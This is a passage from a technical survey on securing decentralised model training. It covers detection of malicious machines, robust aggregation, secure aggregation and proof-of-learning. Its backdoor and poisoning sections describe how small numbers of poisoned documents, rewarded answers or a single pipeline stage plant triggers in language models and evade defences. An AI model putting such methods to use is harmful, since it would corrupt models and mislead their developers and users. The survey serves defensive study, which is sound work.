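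Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose a method called CLASP, which scores each machine by the average loss of the samples that pass through it. Their system sends each sample along a random route, with one machine per stage, and records the final loss. They tested CLASP on a simple statistical model, without training anything, in which the normal loss is 4.5 and a malicious machine raises it by 10 per cent. Suppose there are five stages of five machines each, and one machine is malicious. Its average loss is 4.95. Honest machines in other stages average 4.59, because a fifth of their samples also pass through the malicious machine. Honest machines in the same stage as the malicious one average 4.5, because none of their samples pass through it.

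The method needs accurate loss reports and machines that don't collude across stages. It also needs many samples, and the damage continues while they are being collected. The developers left it out of IOTA's initial release.

### How SENTINEL works

SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues presented in March 2026, checks every message between stages as trusted nodes relay it. These nodes do little computing, and each costs about $0.15 an hour on Amazon's cloud, compared with $1.21 for a machine that trains part of a 4-billion-parameter model.

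Each node keeps a running average of the activations that leave a stage:

m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) h_t

Here h_t is the average over the stage's machines at step t, and β = 0.9. A second running average, with β = 0.8, covers the backward gradients. The node compares each machine's output with the running average from the previous step.

Machines in the same stage work on different batches, so even honest outputs differ from the average. The node measures the difference in four ways:

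- the mean absolute difference
- the squared difference after rescaling both sets of numbers
- the share of entries with opposite signs
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along randomly chosen directions

A machine fails if any of the four measures is out of range. Different measures catch different attacks, and against a mixture of attacks, all four together were clearly more accurate than the best single measure.

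The permitted range depends on recent experience. From the differences it has lately accepted, the node calculates the quartiles q1, q2 and q3, and it flags a new difference d if

|d − q2| ≥ k (q3 − q1)

The usual value of k is 1.5, but the node adjusts it to keep false alarms below a target such as 1 per cent. If the quartiles are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 and k is 1.5, the permitted range is 0.14 to 0.26. A machine at 0.31 fails, and so does one at 0.05, whose output is suspiciously close to the average.

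The node normally expels a machine after five violations, and it cancels one violation after 100 clean steps. It expels a machine immediately if a difference is a hundred times over the threshold. After any failed check, the node flags the batch as tainted for later stages so that honest machines there aren't blamed. During the backward pass, it replaces the affected gradients with the running average, so training continues and the suspected participant sees nothing unusual.

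### How many attackers it catches

Dolatabadi and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accused machines that really were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious machines caught). Most of their tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 machines, in 16 stages of eight. They trained for 5,000 steps, with two or three malicious machines in each stage.

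| Test | F1 (%) | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, activations replaced with zeros | 100 | 3.81 | 3.82 |
| 0.6B, 1% of gradient signs flipped | 0 | 3.99 | 3.82 |
| 0.6B, mixed attacks | 87.8 | 3.83 | 3.82 |
| 1.2B, activations from 100 steps earlier | 54.5 | 3.77 | – |
| 4B on 176 machines, mixed activation attacks | 79.6 | 3.71 | 3.67 |

SENTINEL is very good at stopping crude sabotage. An attack using zeros drove the loss to 11.76 without SENTINEL, but nodes using it expelled the attackers after six or seven steps on average. It also caught attackers who knew the method, kept their own running averages and slowly drifted away from those averages.

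*SENTINEL* claims F1 scores consistently above 90 per cent in its introduction, but above 85 per cent in its conclusion. In the largest test, which used a model with 4 billion parameters, the score was 79.6 per cent and almost a third of the malicious machines went undetected. In the 1.2-billion-parameter test with old activations, most of the machines flagged as malicious were honest.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that the attacks the detection method misses do little damage, and prove under simplifying assumptions that undetected attackers can shift the result only in proportion to the detection threshold. But attackers who reversed or randomly flipped gradient signs were never caught, and the final loss was 0.07 to 0.17 higher than normal. For comparison, the whole advantage of SparseLoCo over DiLoCo in Sarfi and colleagues' experiments was 0.06. The models and datasets were different,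 but damage of this size might be enough for a saboteur working for a competitor.

The method also needs an honest coordinator and honest machines in the first and last stages, which handle the data and compute the loss. The warm-up, which only honest machines may join, took up 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main tests. A separate defence has to protect the step in which machines in the same stage average their weight gradients.

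SENTINEL needs an honest majority in every stage, which is a serious restriction when stages are small. If more than half of a stage's machines look abnormal at once, SENTINEL treats this as a change in the data and drops the alarms. The main tests placed exactly two attackers in each of 16 stages of eight machines. If the same 32 attackers had been assigned at random, the chance of at least one stage having four or more would have been over 80 per cent. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random assignment is safe with high probability when stages are large enough, but for 16 stages of eight their formula gives no guarantee at the 95 per cent level.

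### Useful updates and correct computation

Gauntlet's loss test checks whether an update was useful, and SENTINEL checks whether a machine's output looked normal, but neither verifies that the participant carried out the prescribed computation. *Zeno* (Xie et al.) keeps faulty updates by design when they rank among the good ones, because such updates don't harm training.

Lidin and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage. They describe paid training as a generalisation of verification in which participants compete to find better methods. They object that recomputation cannot accommodate participants who improve on the instructions, for instance by using more data. Their view makes sense if the goal is a good model at low cost.

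An auditor would see the same freedom as a gap. In the earlier example of universities and volunteers training a medical model, one participant might train on stolen patient records as well as its assigned papers. Its update could still pass Gauntlet's tests by lowering the loss on both the assigned and the random text, and the extra data might even earn the participant a higher payment. A participant that follows every instruction, meanwhile, may score badly because its batch was unusual.

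IOTA's validators, by contrast, secretly pick a machine, rerun part of its work and check that the results are nearly the same. A participant, or "miner", who found a better way to train would fail this check, and Quinque and colleagues accept that the design "does not give power to the miner to innovate algorithmically".

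## Poisoned updates, poisoned data and backdoors

Gauntlet and SENTINEL try to identify bad participants and exclude them. Robust aggregation changes how a run combines updates, so that a few bad ones do little damage even if nobody identifies the senders. Most work on robust aggregation assumes data parallelism. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, through fault or malice.

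### Why averaging fails

Suppose four participants propose changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 10 to one weight. The mean is 3.25, about three times what the honest participants proposed. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 1.05. If the last participant sent a million instead of 10, the mean would rise to about 250,000, but the median would stay at 1.05.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that a single participant that knows the other updates can make any weighted average equal any value, as long as its own weight isn't zero. In the example, sending −23 would make the mean exactly −5. Gauntlet scales updates to similar sizes, which removes most of this power, but each participant can still choose the direction of its update.

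### Median, Krum and centred clipping

The simplest replacement for the average is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median separately for each weight. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed it together with the trimmed mean, which discards the same share of the highest and lowest proposals for each weight and averages the rest. They showed that, even for simple bowl-shaped loss functions, no method can guarantee an error smaller than roughly

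α/√n + 1/√(nm)

where m is the number of participants, n the number of data points each one holds, and α the malicious share. The second term shrinks as more participants join, but the first does not. A run therefore can't dilute its attackers by growing if their share stays the same.

The median also treats each weight separately, so small errors in many weights can add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), under weak assumptions about the gradients, the median's worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of about 270,000 for a model with 72 billion parameters. Such a loose guarantee is of little use to an auditor, although the median may work much better in practice.

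Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one participant's entire update. With n participants, of whom at most f are malicious, it gives each update the score

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates V_j closest to V_i. The update with the lowest score wins. Suppose five participants send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 10, and f is 1. Each score then covers the two nearest neighbours. The update 1.1 scores 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, the other honest updates score between 0.10 and 0.25, and the update 10 scores about 155. Krum chooses 1.1.

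The score must leave out distant updates, because otherwise one malicious participant could drag the centre of the group far away and an accomplice could get its update chosen by placing it near that centre. Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n and assumes that honest participants draw their data from the same source. Krum also wastes work, since it would discard all but one of the roughly 17 updates in a typical round of Covenant-72B. A variant called MultiKrum averages several of the best-scoring updates instead.

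Centred clipping keeps every update but limits how far each can pull the result. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, define it as

v_new = v + (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

where x_i is participant i's update, v is a starting point, normally the previous round's result, and τ is the greatest distance at which an update still counts in full. With v = 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 10 pull by 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5, which gives 1.125. An update of a million would give the same result.

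In image-recognition tests with 25 participants, centred clipping beat the median, the trimmed mean and Krum under almost every attack. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof for the method covers only runs in which at most 10 per cent of participants are malicious, and its bound contains a constant of 4,000. They did not try to improve either number.

### The limit of one half

No aggregation rule can work once half the participants are malicious. If ten participants send updates near one value and ten send updates near another, the updates alone don't show which group is honest.

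Below that limit, some error remains. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure it with a coefficient κ:

‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the honest updates from x̄)

Here F is the result of the rule and x̄ is the average of the honest updates, which nobody can compute directly because nobody knows who is honest. A κ of 0 would mean that F always equals x̄. For every possible rule, κ is at least f/(n − 2f), which grows without limit as f approaches n/2.

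Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. Its formulas and the general lower limit give the following values for 20 participants. The MultiKrum column assumes that the rule averages the n − f best-scoring updates.

| Malicious participants out of 20 | Lowest possible κ for any rule | Krum | MultiKrum |
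|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.9 to 6.2 | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 8.7 | 2.0 to 5.8 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 to 17.5 | 2.0 to 17.3 |

Each range runs from the proven lower bound to the proven upper bound, which are still far apart. MultiKrum has a clear advantage when there are few attackers, but with eight, the bounds hardly distinguish it from Krum, and the squared error may be many times larger than the normal variation among honest participants.

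In an open run, all these results count identifiers as participants, even if one owner controls several. In a round of Covenant-72B with 17 accepted updates, an owner who submitted nine of them would have had a majority, and none of these guarantees would have applied.

### Honest participants with different data

Since κ multiplies the variation among honest updates, the guarantees weaken as honest participants become less alike. In the medical model from the earlier example, a children's hospital would send updates quite unlike those of the other participants, so an aggregation rule could not easily distinguish it from an attacker. Excluding the hospital would make the model worse for children, but accepting updates that unusual would let attackers' updates deviate further too.

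Allouah and colleagues describe how this affects training. If G² is the largest average squared difference between the honest participants' gradients and their mean, then after T steps the squared gradient of the honest participants' loss, which would be zero at a minimum, is at most

4κG² + C/T

where C depends on the starting point and the shape of the loss. Longer training reduces only the second term. No algorithm can avoid an error on the order of (f/n)G², but the median and Krum can do much worse, because their κ stays around 1 even when attackers are very rare. As a remedy, Allouah and colleagues first replace each update with the average of its n − f nearest neighbours, itself included, and then apply one of the usual rules. This brings the error down to the unavoidable order of magnitude for any malicious share below one half.

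The median and Krum can fail even when everyone is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, where taking medians gives too low a result however many participants there are. They also trained classifiers of handwritten digits on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and so on. With 16 participants and no attackers, the classifiers trained using the median or Krum learned to recognise only the two most common digits.

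Karimireddy and colleagues warn that language data tend to be similarly skewed. Text in a rare language or on an obscure subject could be lost in the same way as the rare digits. Developers of an open run therefore have a reason to prefer clipping or scaling, which keep unusual updates, even though their guarantees are weak.

### Small deviations that add up

When honest updates differ in sign, a malicious minority can reverse the sign of the median. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest gradients, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious ones, −4 and −2. The honest mean is 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves the wrong way.

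Those malicious values are easy to spot, but *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that attackers can also do serious harm with small, coordinated changes. With 20 per cent of participants corrupt, the attack cut the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by 50 per cent. It got past every defence that existed at the time, and the attackers didn't need to know the honest participants' data.

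Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, but a consistent bias does not. Suppose 20 participants each propose a change to a weight in every round, and their proposals scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 1. If four of them shift their proposals by 0.5 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.1, which is less than its typical random error of about 0.22. After 1,000 rounds, the shifts add up to 100, while the random errors add up to only about 7.

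Karimireddy and colleagues prove that every rule for combining updates that ignores earlier rounds, including the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, is vulnerable to attackers who add a small, steady bias. To counter this, they use momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients. Averaging over ten rounds cuts the variance of honest updates to about a tenth but leaves a steady bias as large as before, which makes the bias easier to spot.

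The remedy assumes that the same participants are malicious throughout. If attackers can return under new names, the proof of failure applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. A permissionless run does not require registration, and even in Pluralis-8B, which checked newcomers, machines came and went throughout the run.

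### Why backdoors are harder to stop

Robust aggregation guarantees a limit on how far the result can move from the honest average, but a small change in the weights can still greatly change the model's response to one rare input. Karimireddy and colleagues treat backdoors as a separate, unsolved problem.

Loss tests don't help much either. A participant can train properly on its assigned text while also teaching the model a hidden response, so its update lowers the loss on ordinary text, as an honest participant's would.

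In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), averaging cancelled out most of an ordinary backdoored update, and the shared model soon lost the rest. However, a participant that sent a greatly enlarged update could replace the shared model with its own in a single round. Limits on the size of updates prevent this, but according to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), attackers got past such limits by keeping the size and variance of their updates within the permitted range.

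In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Krum selected a single attacker's malicious update in 26 of 40 training rounds with ten participants. The attacker achieved its goal, and the model still performed well on its normal task. Baruch and colleagues also planted backdoors in two image classifiers without reducing their accuracy.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade as honest training continues, and that an attacker replacing the whole model is less realistic in practice. But an attacker can keep sending poisoned updates, or join near the end of a run, when the backdoor has little time to fade.

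### About 250 documents

A participant can plant a backdoor without sending a dishonest update, by poisoning the data and then following the training procedure exactly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much poisoned data this takes.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, and also tried half and double that at the two smallest sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the model was supposed to behave normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the generated text by more than 50.

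The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor was about as strong in the largest models as in the smallest, although the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two other experiments. In one, the researchers continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well the attack worked.

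Producing gibberish is much simpler than, say, sabotaging code only for certain users, and more complex behaviour might need more examples. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted during initial training survive realistic safety training. The result is good evidence that a larger dataset offers little protection by itself, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can make a finished chatbot dangerous.

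### What this means for a run with 20 participants

Suppose 20 participants train a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, and each supplies an equal share of 13 billion. The 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.003 per cent of one participant's share, or about one token in 31,000.

If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones (about 1,680 tokens), the share contains 7.7 million documents. An inspector would have to read a random sample of about 93,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document. An inspector who didn't know which participant to suspect would have to sample nearly 1.9 million documents from the whole dataset to have the same chance. The inspector would still have to recognise a poisoned document on reading it. Obvious gibberish is easy to filter out automatically, but documents written to look normal are harder to filter.

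Having more participants makes the problem worse. With 1,000 of them, each would supply 260 million tokens, and 250 poisoned documents would still be only 0.16 per cent of one participant's share. Any participant could still supply enough poison, and there would be 50 times as many participants to trust.

These figures assume that poison works as well in a shared run as in a centralised one. That should hold when participants average their gradients at every step, because the result is the same gradient that one machine would compute from the combined batch. With many local steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo, the effect could be stronger or weaker. Taking the median of participants' updates instead of the mean might suppress the poison, since only one participant in 20 would be pushing in that direction, but it would also suppress anything legitimate that only one participant's data contained.

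### Hosted data and private data

Covenant AI and Pluralis each chose one dataset and distributed it to participants. This makes data poisoning harder, because the organisers can filter the text once and publish a commitment to it, and outsiders can search it for suspicious documents. But Gauntlet does not stop participants from adding other text, so a participant could still add the 250 poisoned documents.

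Hosting also doesn't make the original text trustworthy. Most of it comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27 per cent of a typical training dataset. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

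When participants bring their own data, as in federated learning, only the participant who owns the data can search it for poison. If the data come from hospitals, an outsider can't ask for even a sample without raising privacy problems. The participant may not know about the poison, because someone else could have inserted it. They would then pass both a check on whether they followed the training procedure and any test of their honesty.

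### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives participants another way to influence the model. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program gives each one a reward, such as 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. Training then uses the relative score

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r_i is the reward for answer i. A positive score makes all the words in the answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

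*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this method is largely immune to poisoned human ratings because it doesn't use any. That holds as long as the developer's own machines write the answers. In a shared run, untrusted participants write them, and the single score for each answer becomes a weakness. Suppose an attacker writes three of the 12 answers to a prompt, all correct but containing an irrelevant phrase. Three of the nine honest answers are also correct. The six correct answers score +1 and the six wrong ones score −1. The attacker wrote only a quarter of the answers, but the phrase appears in half of the answers that training reinforces.

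Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested attacks of this kind on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Three participants were honest and one was malicious, and the malicious one supplied 25 per cent of the answers. They ran each experiment five times. They also tested two defences. In the first, honest participants checked that every word in an answer was among the 50 most likely at that point according to their own copy of the model. In the second, a separate 14-billion-parameter model judged each answer.

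| Behaviour taught to the honest models | Result without a defence | Probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting an irrelevant phrase | Almost 100% of answers within 40 iterations | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Calculating 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% | Did not stop it | Worked at first, unlearned after about iteration 50 |
| Importing an attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
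| Writing needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The judge model also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions in a sample from the original dataset. A larger judge was not always better. One with 32 billion parameters accepted 37 per cent of the answers with the irrelevant phrase, compared with fewer than 4 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter judge. None of the attackers tried to get around the defences, so one who did try might succeed more often than these results suggest.

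The success of these attacks also depends on who chooses the prompts. When all participants answered the same prompts, the phrase attack failed if the attacker supplied only a very small share of the answers. When participants chose their own prompts, the arithmetic attack worked almost as well with fewer malicious participants, because the attacker wrote every answer in its groups. Assigning prompts centrally and mixing answers from several participants is therefore a precaution that adds little overhead.

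These behaviours appeared without any trigger, so ordinary testing could have revealed them. The experiments show how easily false or unwanted content can spread through rewarded answers, but not how well a hidden backdoor would spread this way. Fingerprint checks like those in INTELLECT-2 should catch text that an attacker wrote by hand, but they are less likely to catch an attacker who has the model write many answers and submits only the ones they like.

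### A backdoor from one stage of a pipeline

Under pipeline parallelism, a participant may hold only a few layers and never see the text. Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, showed that such a participant can still plant a backdoor. They split a chat model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance, with the attacker controlling only the second stage.

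Another model then classified the chat model's responses to harmful requests as safe or unsafe. About 80 per cent were safe without the trigger, roughly the same as after honest fine-tuning, but only 6 per cent were safe with it. The attack barely changed the validation loss, so the usual training curves would not have revealed it. After additional safety training, the backdoor still worked for about 60 per cent of harmful requests.

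The experiment was small, and the attacker had some advantages. It had a copy of the original model and knew which layers it would hold. It was also the only machine in its stage, so no other machine had a copy of those layers to compare. In a run like Pluralis-8B, several machines hold the same layers and average their changes, which should weaken a single attacker, but a few colluding machines could form a majority in a small stage.

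SENTINEL may not catch such an attack, because Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it to stop attacks that disrupt training, and this one barely does.

### Secure aggregation

Robust aggregation, loss tests and copying checks all need access to individual updates, which could reveal private data. To prevent this, federated learning often uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals the sum of the participants' updates but not the individual updates.

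In the basic scheme, each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to their value and the other subtracts from theirs. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara want to add up their values, 5, 3 and 4. Anna and Ben agree on the mask 20, Anna and Clara on 7, and Ben and Clara on 11.

| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | + 20 + 7 | 32 |
| Ben | 3 | − 20 + 11 | −6 |
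| Clara | 4 | − 7 − 11 | −14 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 32, −6 and −14. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is still 12. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, which makes each masked value look completely random. They also let the remaining participants reconstruct the masks of someone who drops out, because otherwise a single lost connection would make the sum wrong.

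If Clara sends an update of 1,000 instead of 4, the sum becomes 1,008, so the server can detect a problem but can't identify who caused it. If she sends a backdoored update of normal size, the server can't detect the problem either. The server never has Clara's individual update, so it can't take a median, compute Krum's distances or test whether her update lowers the loss.

Open runs on public text can avoid this conflict by publishing all updates, as Covenant-72B did, but participants with private data can't. Nobody else can inspect their data, so their individual updates are the remaining evidence of poisoning, and secure aggregation hides those updates.

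### Checking updates without seeing them

Shayan, Fung and colleagues (2018), in *Biscotti*, proposed a compromise. Each participant adds random noise to its update and shows the noisy version to a committee, which uses MultiKrum to filter out suspicious ones. The committee signs a commitment to the original update. A second committee then adds up the accepted originals from secret shares, pieces that reveal nothing individually. The commitments have the useful property that

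commitment(Δ_1 + Δ_2) = commitment(Δ_1) × commitment(Δ_2)

so anyone can check the sum without seeing the updates behind it.

In tests where attackers deliberately mislabelled data, the system withstood attacks by up to 30 per cent of participants. Training a simple digit classifier with 200 participants took 266.7 minutes, 14 times as long as with a comparable federated system. Shayan and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors and attackers who adapt to the defence. In this design, noise strong enough to hide a hospital's patients can also hide a small malicious deviation.

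Alternatively, each participant can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the norm (overall size) of its hidden update is at most an agreed bound B and reveals nothing else about the update. The server discards any update without a valid proof and adds up the rest as usual. With 20 participants, no single update can move the average by more than B/20, so nobody can replace the whole model in one round.

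Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, but the clipping then has to happen on the participant's own machine before masking, and a malicious participant would skip it. A proof of this kind could enforce the clipping. It would limit only the size of an update, not its direction, so the small, coordinated deviations that Baruch and colleagues studied would still be possible, as would backdoors that fit within the bound. The organisers also have to choose the bound B, which cuts off useful updates from participants with unusual data if it is too low and hardly restrains anyone if it is too high.

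Protected hardware would allow more thorough checks. Participants could encrypt their updates so that only a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor, could read them. A program inside it could compare the updates, run loss tests, discard the worst and release only the combined result. Participants would have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer, and they would need evidence that the hardware was running the agreed program. The program would have no better tests than an ordinary validator, so it would be no more likely to detect a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

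## Proof-of-learning: replaying a log of the training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed checking the computation that produced an update, whereas loss tests and robust aggregation check only the update. The trainer logs the run, and a verifier replays parts of it to see whether the recorded training leads from one recorded state to the next. The method was intended both for developers who need to prove that they trained a model somebody else claims, and for model owners who want to check the work of strangers they paid to train it.

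### What the prover logs and the verifier replays

During training, the prover records:

- the model's weights after every k steps
- which training examples went into each batch, in order
- a hash of those examples
- the settings for each step, such as the learning rate and the optimiser

The prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. If someone else submits a copy, it will have a later timestamp.

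The verifier begins with the first weights in the log. If the prover claims to have started from random weights, the verifier uses a statistical test to compare each layer's weights with the distribution the prover declared. The test is sensitive to even brief training. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, a small image classifier failed it after seven training steps on average, and a larger one failed after a single step. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.

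Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves in each epoch (one pass through the data). For each of these segments, it loads the earlier checkpoint, checks the examples against their hashes and repeats the k steps. It accepts the segment if

d(θ_(i+1), g(θ_i, x_i)) ≤ ε

where θ_i and θ_(i+1) are the logged checkpoints, x_i is the data listed for the segment, g is the agreed training procedure, d is a measure of distance and ε is the tolerance.

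Jia and colleagues chose to replay the steps that changed the weights most, because a forger who joins two unrelated runs leaves a big jump between them. Their runs had 390 steps per epoch, so they estimated that replaying one random step per epoch would have only a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

### Why the replay needs a tolerance

If ε were zero, honest provers would often fail, because two machines rarely produce exactly the same numbers. The small differences also grow during training. Jia and colleagues trained a classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The two final models were 96 per cent as far apart as models trained independently. When they replayed single steps, the difference was about 0.1 per cent of that distance. Software settings that remove some of the randomness reduced the difference for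 the whole run to 57 per cent of that distance, but they made training slower and the model less accurate, and they did not help with a larger classifier.

A verifier has to replay short segments, each from a logged checkpoint, so that errors cannot build up. The tolerance must be larger than the error of an honest replay and much smaller than the distance between independent models.

Short segments require many checkpoints. The table applies Jia and colleagues' formulas for storage and computation to their 78,000-step run, with a classifier of about 270,000 weights stored at 32 bits each. The last column assumes that the verifier checks five segments per epoch, or one if the epoch has only one segment.

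| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints | Storage for the classifier | Storage for a model with 72 billion weights | Share of training replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 22 PB | 1.3% |
| 12 | 6,500 | 7 GB | 1.9 PB | 15% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 58 TB | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that developers often save a checkpoint every epoch anyway, and that a log of only these checkpoints would still keep the replay error well below the error from repeating the whole run. Keeping such a log takes the prover almost no extra work, but the verifier has to repeat all the training. Storing weights at 16 bits halves the storage and adds little error.

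The verifier also needs the data for the segments it replays. Over E epochs of S steps, it can expect to see a share of the dataset equal to

1 − (1 − Qk/S)^E

With checkpoints every 12 steps and five checks per epoch, training for 200 epochs would reveal practically every image to the verifier. Training a language model on its data once would reveal 15 per cent of the data, which could still be too much if the data are patient records.

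### How the claim of security failed

Jia and colleagues argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as honest training. They showed that several ways of faking one either took a lot of computing or were easy to detect, but they could not prove the general claim and offered a central part of it as a conjecture.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues soon refuted that claim in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021). They reported that someone with only the final model and the training data could produce a log that passed verification, using much less computation than training.

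All seven inventors of proof-of-learning then helped to re-examine it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not get one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks to work. Another worked only if the attacker could choose how often to save checkpoints, which the verifier should decide. But Fang and colleagues devised attacks that needed less computation and worked even when the attacker could not make that choice. They traced the problem to three assumptions.

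Training steps vary greatly in size, so a tolerance that suits a large update is far too loose for a small one. Jia and colleagues had assumed that one fixed tolerance would suit every step. Fang and colleagues produced false logs that passed even when the verifier replayed every update. Making these logs took at most about one forward pass per checkpoint, whereas honest training takes the equivalent of three for every step.

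The method also relied on the rest of the updates being genuine if the largest ones were. Fang and colleagues showed that a forger who knows the selection rule can control which updates the verifier picks. With Q set to five, all five updates the verifier picked in every epoch were genuine, so it missed every false one. Jia and colleagues had noticed this risk and suggested also checking some randomly chosen segments.

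The remaining assumption was that knowing the final weights does not reduce the computation needed to produce a genuine log ending in them. Fang and colleagues could not break this assumption. In one test, they searched the dataset for training examples that would move a newly initialised model closer to the stolen one, and found none. This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a better method of attack.

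A formal guarantee would require settling all three points. Fang and colleagues prove that, for any required rate of accepting honest steps, each step has a smallest tolerance that achieves it. But calculating that tolerance would require an exact model of the numerical noise, which depends on the prover's hardware and software. Nobody knows how to choose a few updates so that checking them establishes that the rest are correct. Whether knowing the final weights helps a forger is an open question in the mathematics of deep learning, because a large model's loss has many minima and training can reach each one by many paths.

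### Repairs

The simplest repair makes the tolerance depend on the size of the update. If g is the logged change in the weights and g′ the replayed one, Fang and colleagues suggest accepting the segment only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, this stopped every attack known at the time. The test is still loose, because the angle between the two changes could be 50 degrees. It must be below 60 degrees, since the difference between the changes is the shortest side of the triangle they form. Fang and colleagues also want provers to commit to all their data when they submit the log, so that nobody can invent suitable data after learning which segments the verifier will check.

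In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) accept that some cheating will go undetected and try to make it unprofitable. The prover must use assigned random seeds, which leaves so little unexplained variation that the verifier can set a very small tolerance for mismatches. The verifier then replays randomly chosen stages. Suppose training costs $80, the payment is $100, and the prover skips a tenth of the stages to save $8. If the verifier replays one random stage and withholds the payment after a mismatch, the prover loses an average of $10 in payment, more than the $8 saved. Skipping more stages increases both the savings and the risk of losing the payment.

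In Zhao and colleagues' method, the verifier has to replay a share of the training proportional to (log E)/E for a run of E epochs, or to 1/E if the prover puts down a deposit about as large as the reward. This share shrinks as the number of epochs grows, whereas it stays constant in Jia and colleagues' method. To benefit, a language model trained for a single epoch would need its training divided into stages in some other way. Zhao and colleagues also include the prover's identity in the seed, so that a stolen log fails verification under another name.

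This approach is suited to deterring idle participants who want to be paid. It gives much less protection against a saboteur or someone planting a backdoor, because their gain comes from outside the scheme. In the example, the risk of losing $100 would not deter a competitor who stood to gain $1 million.

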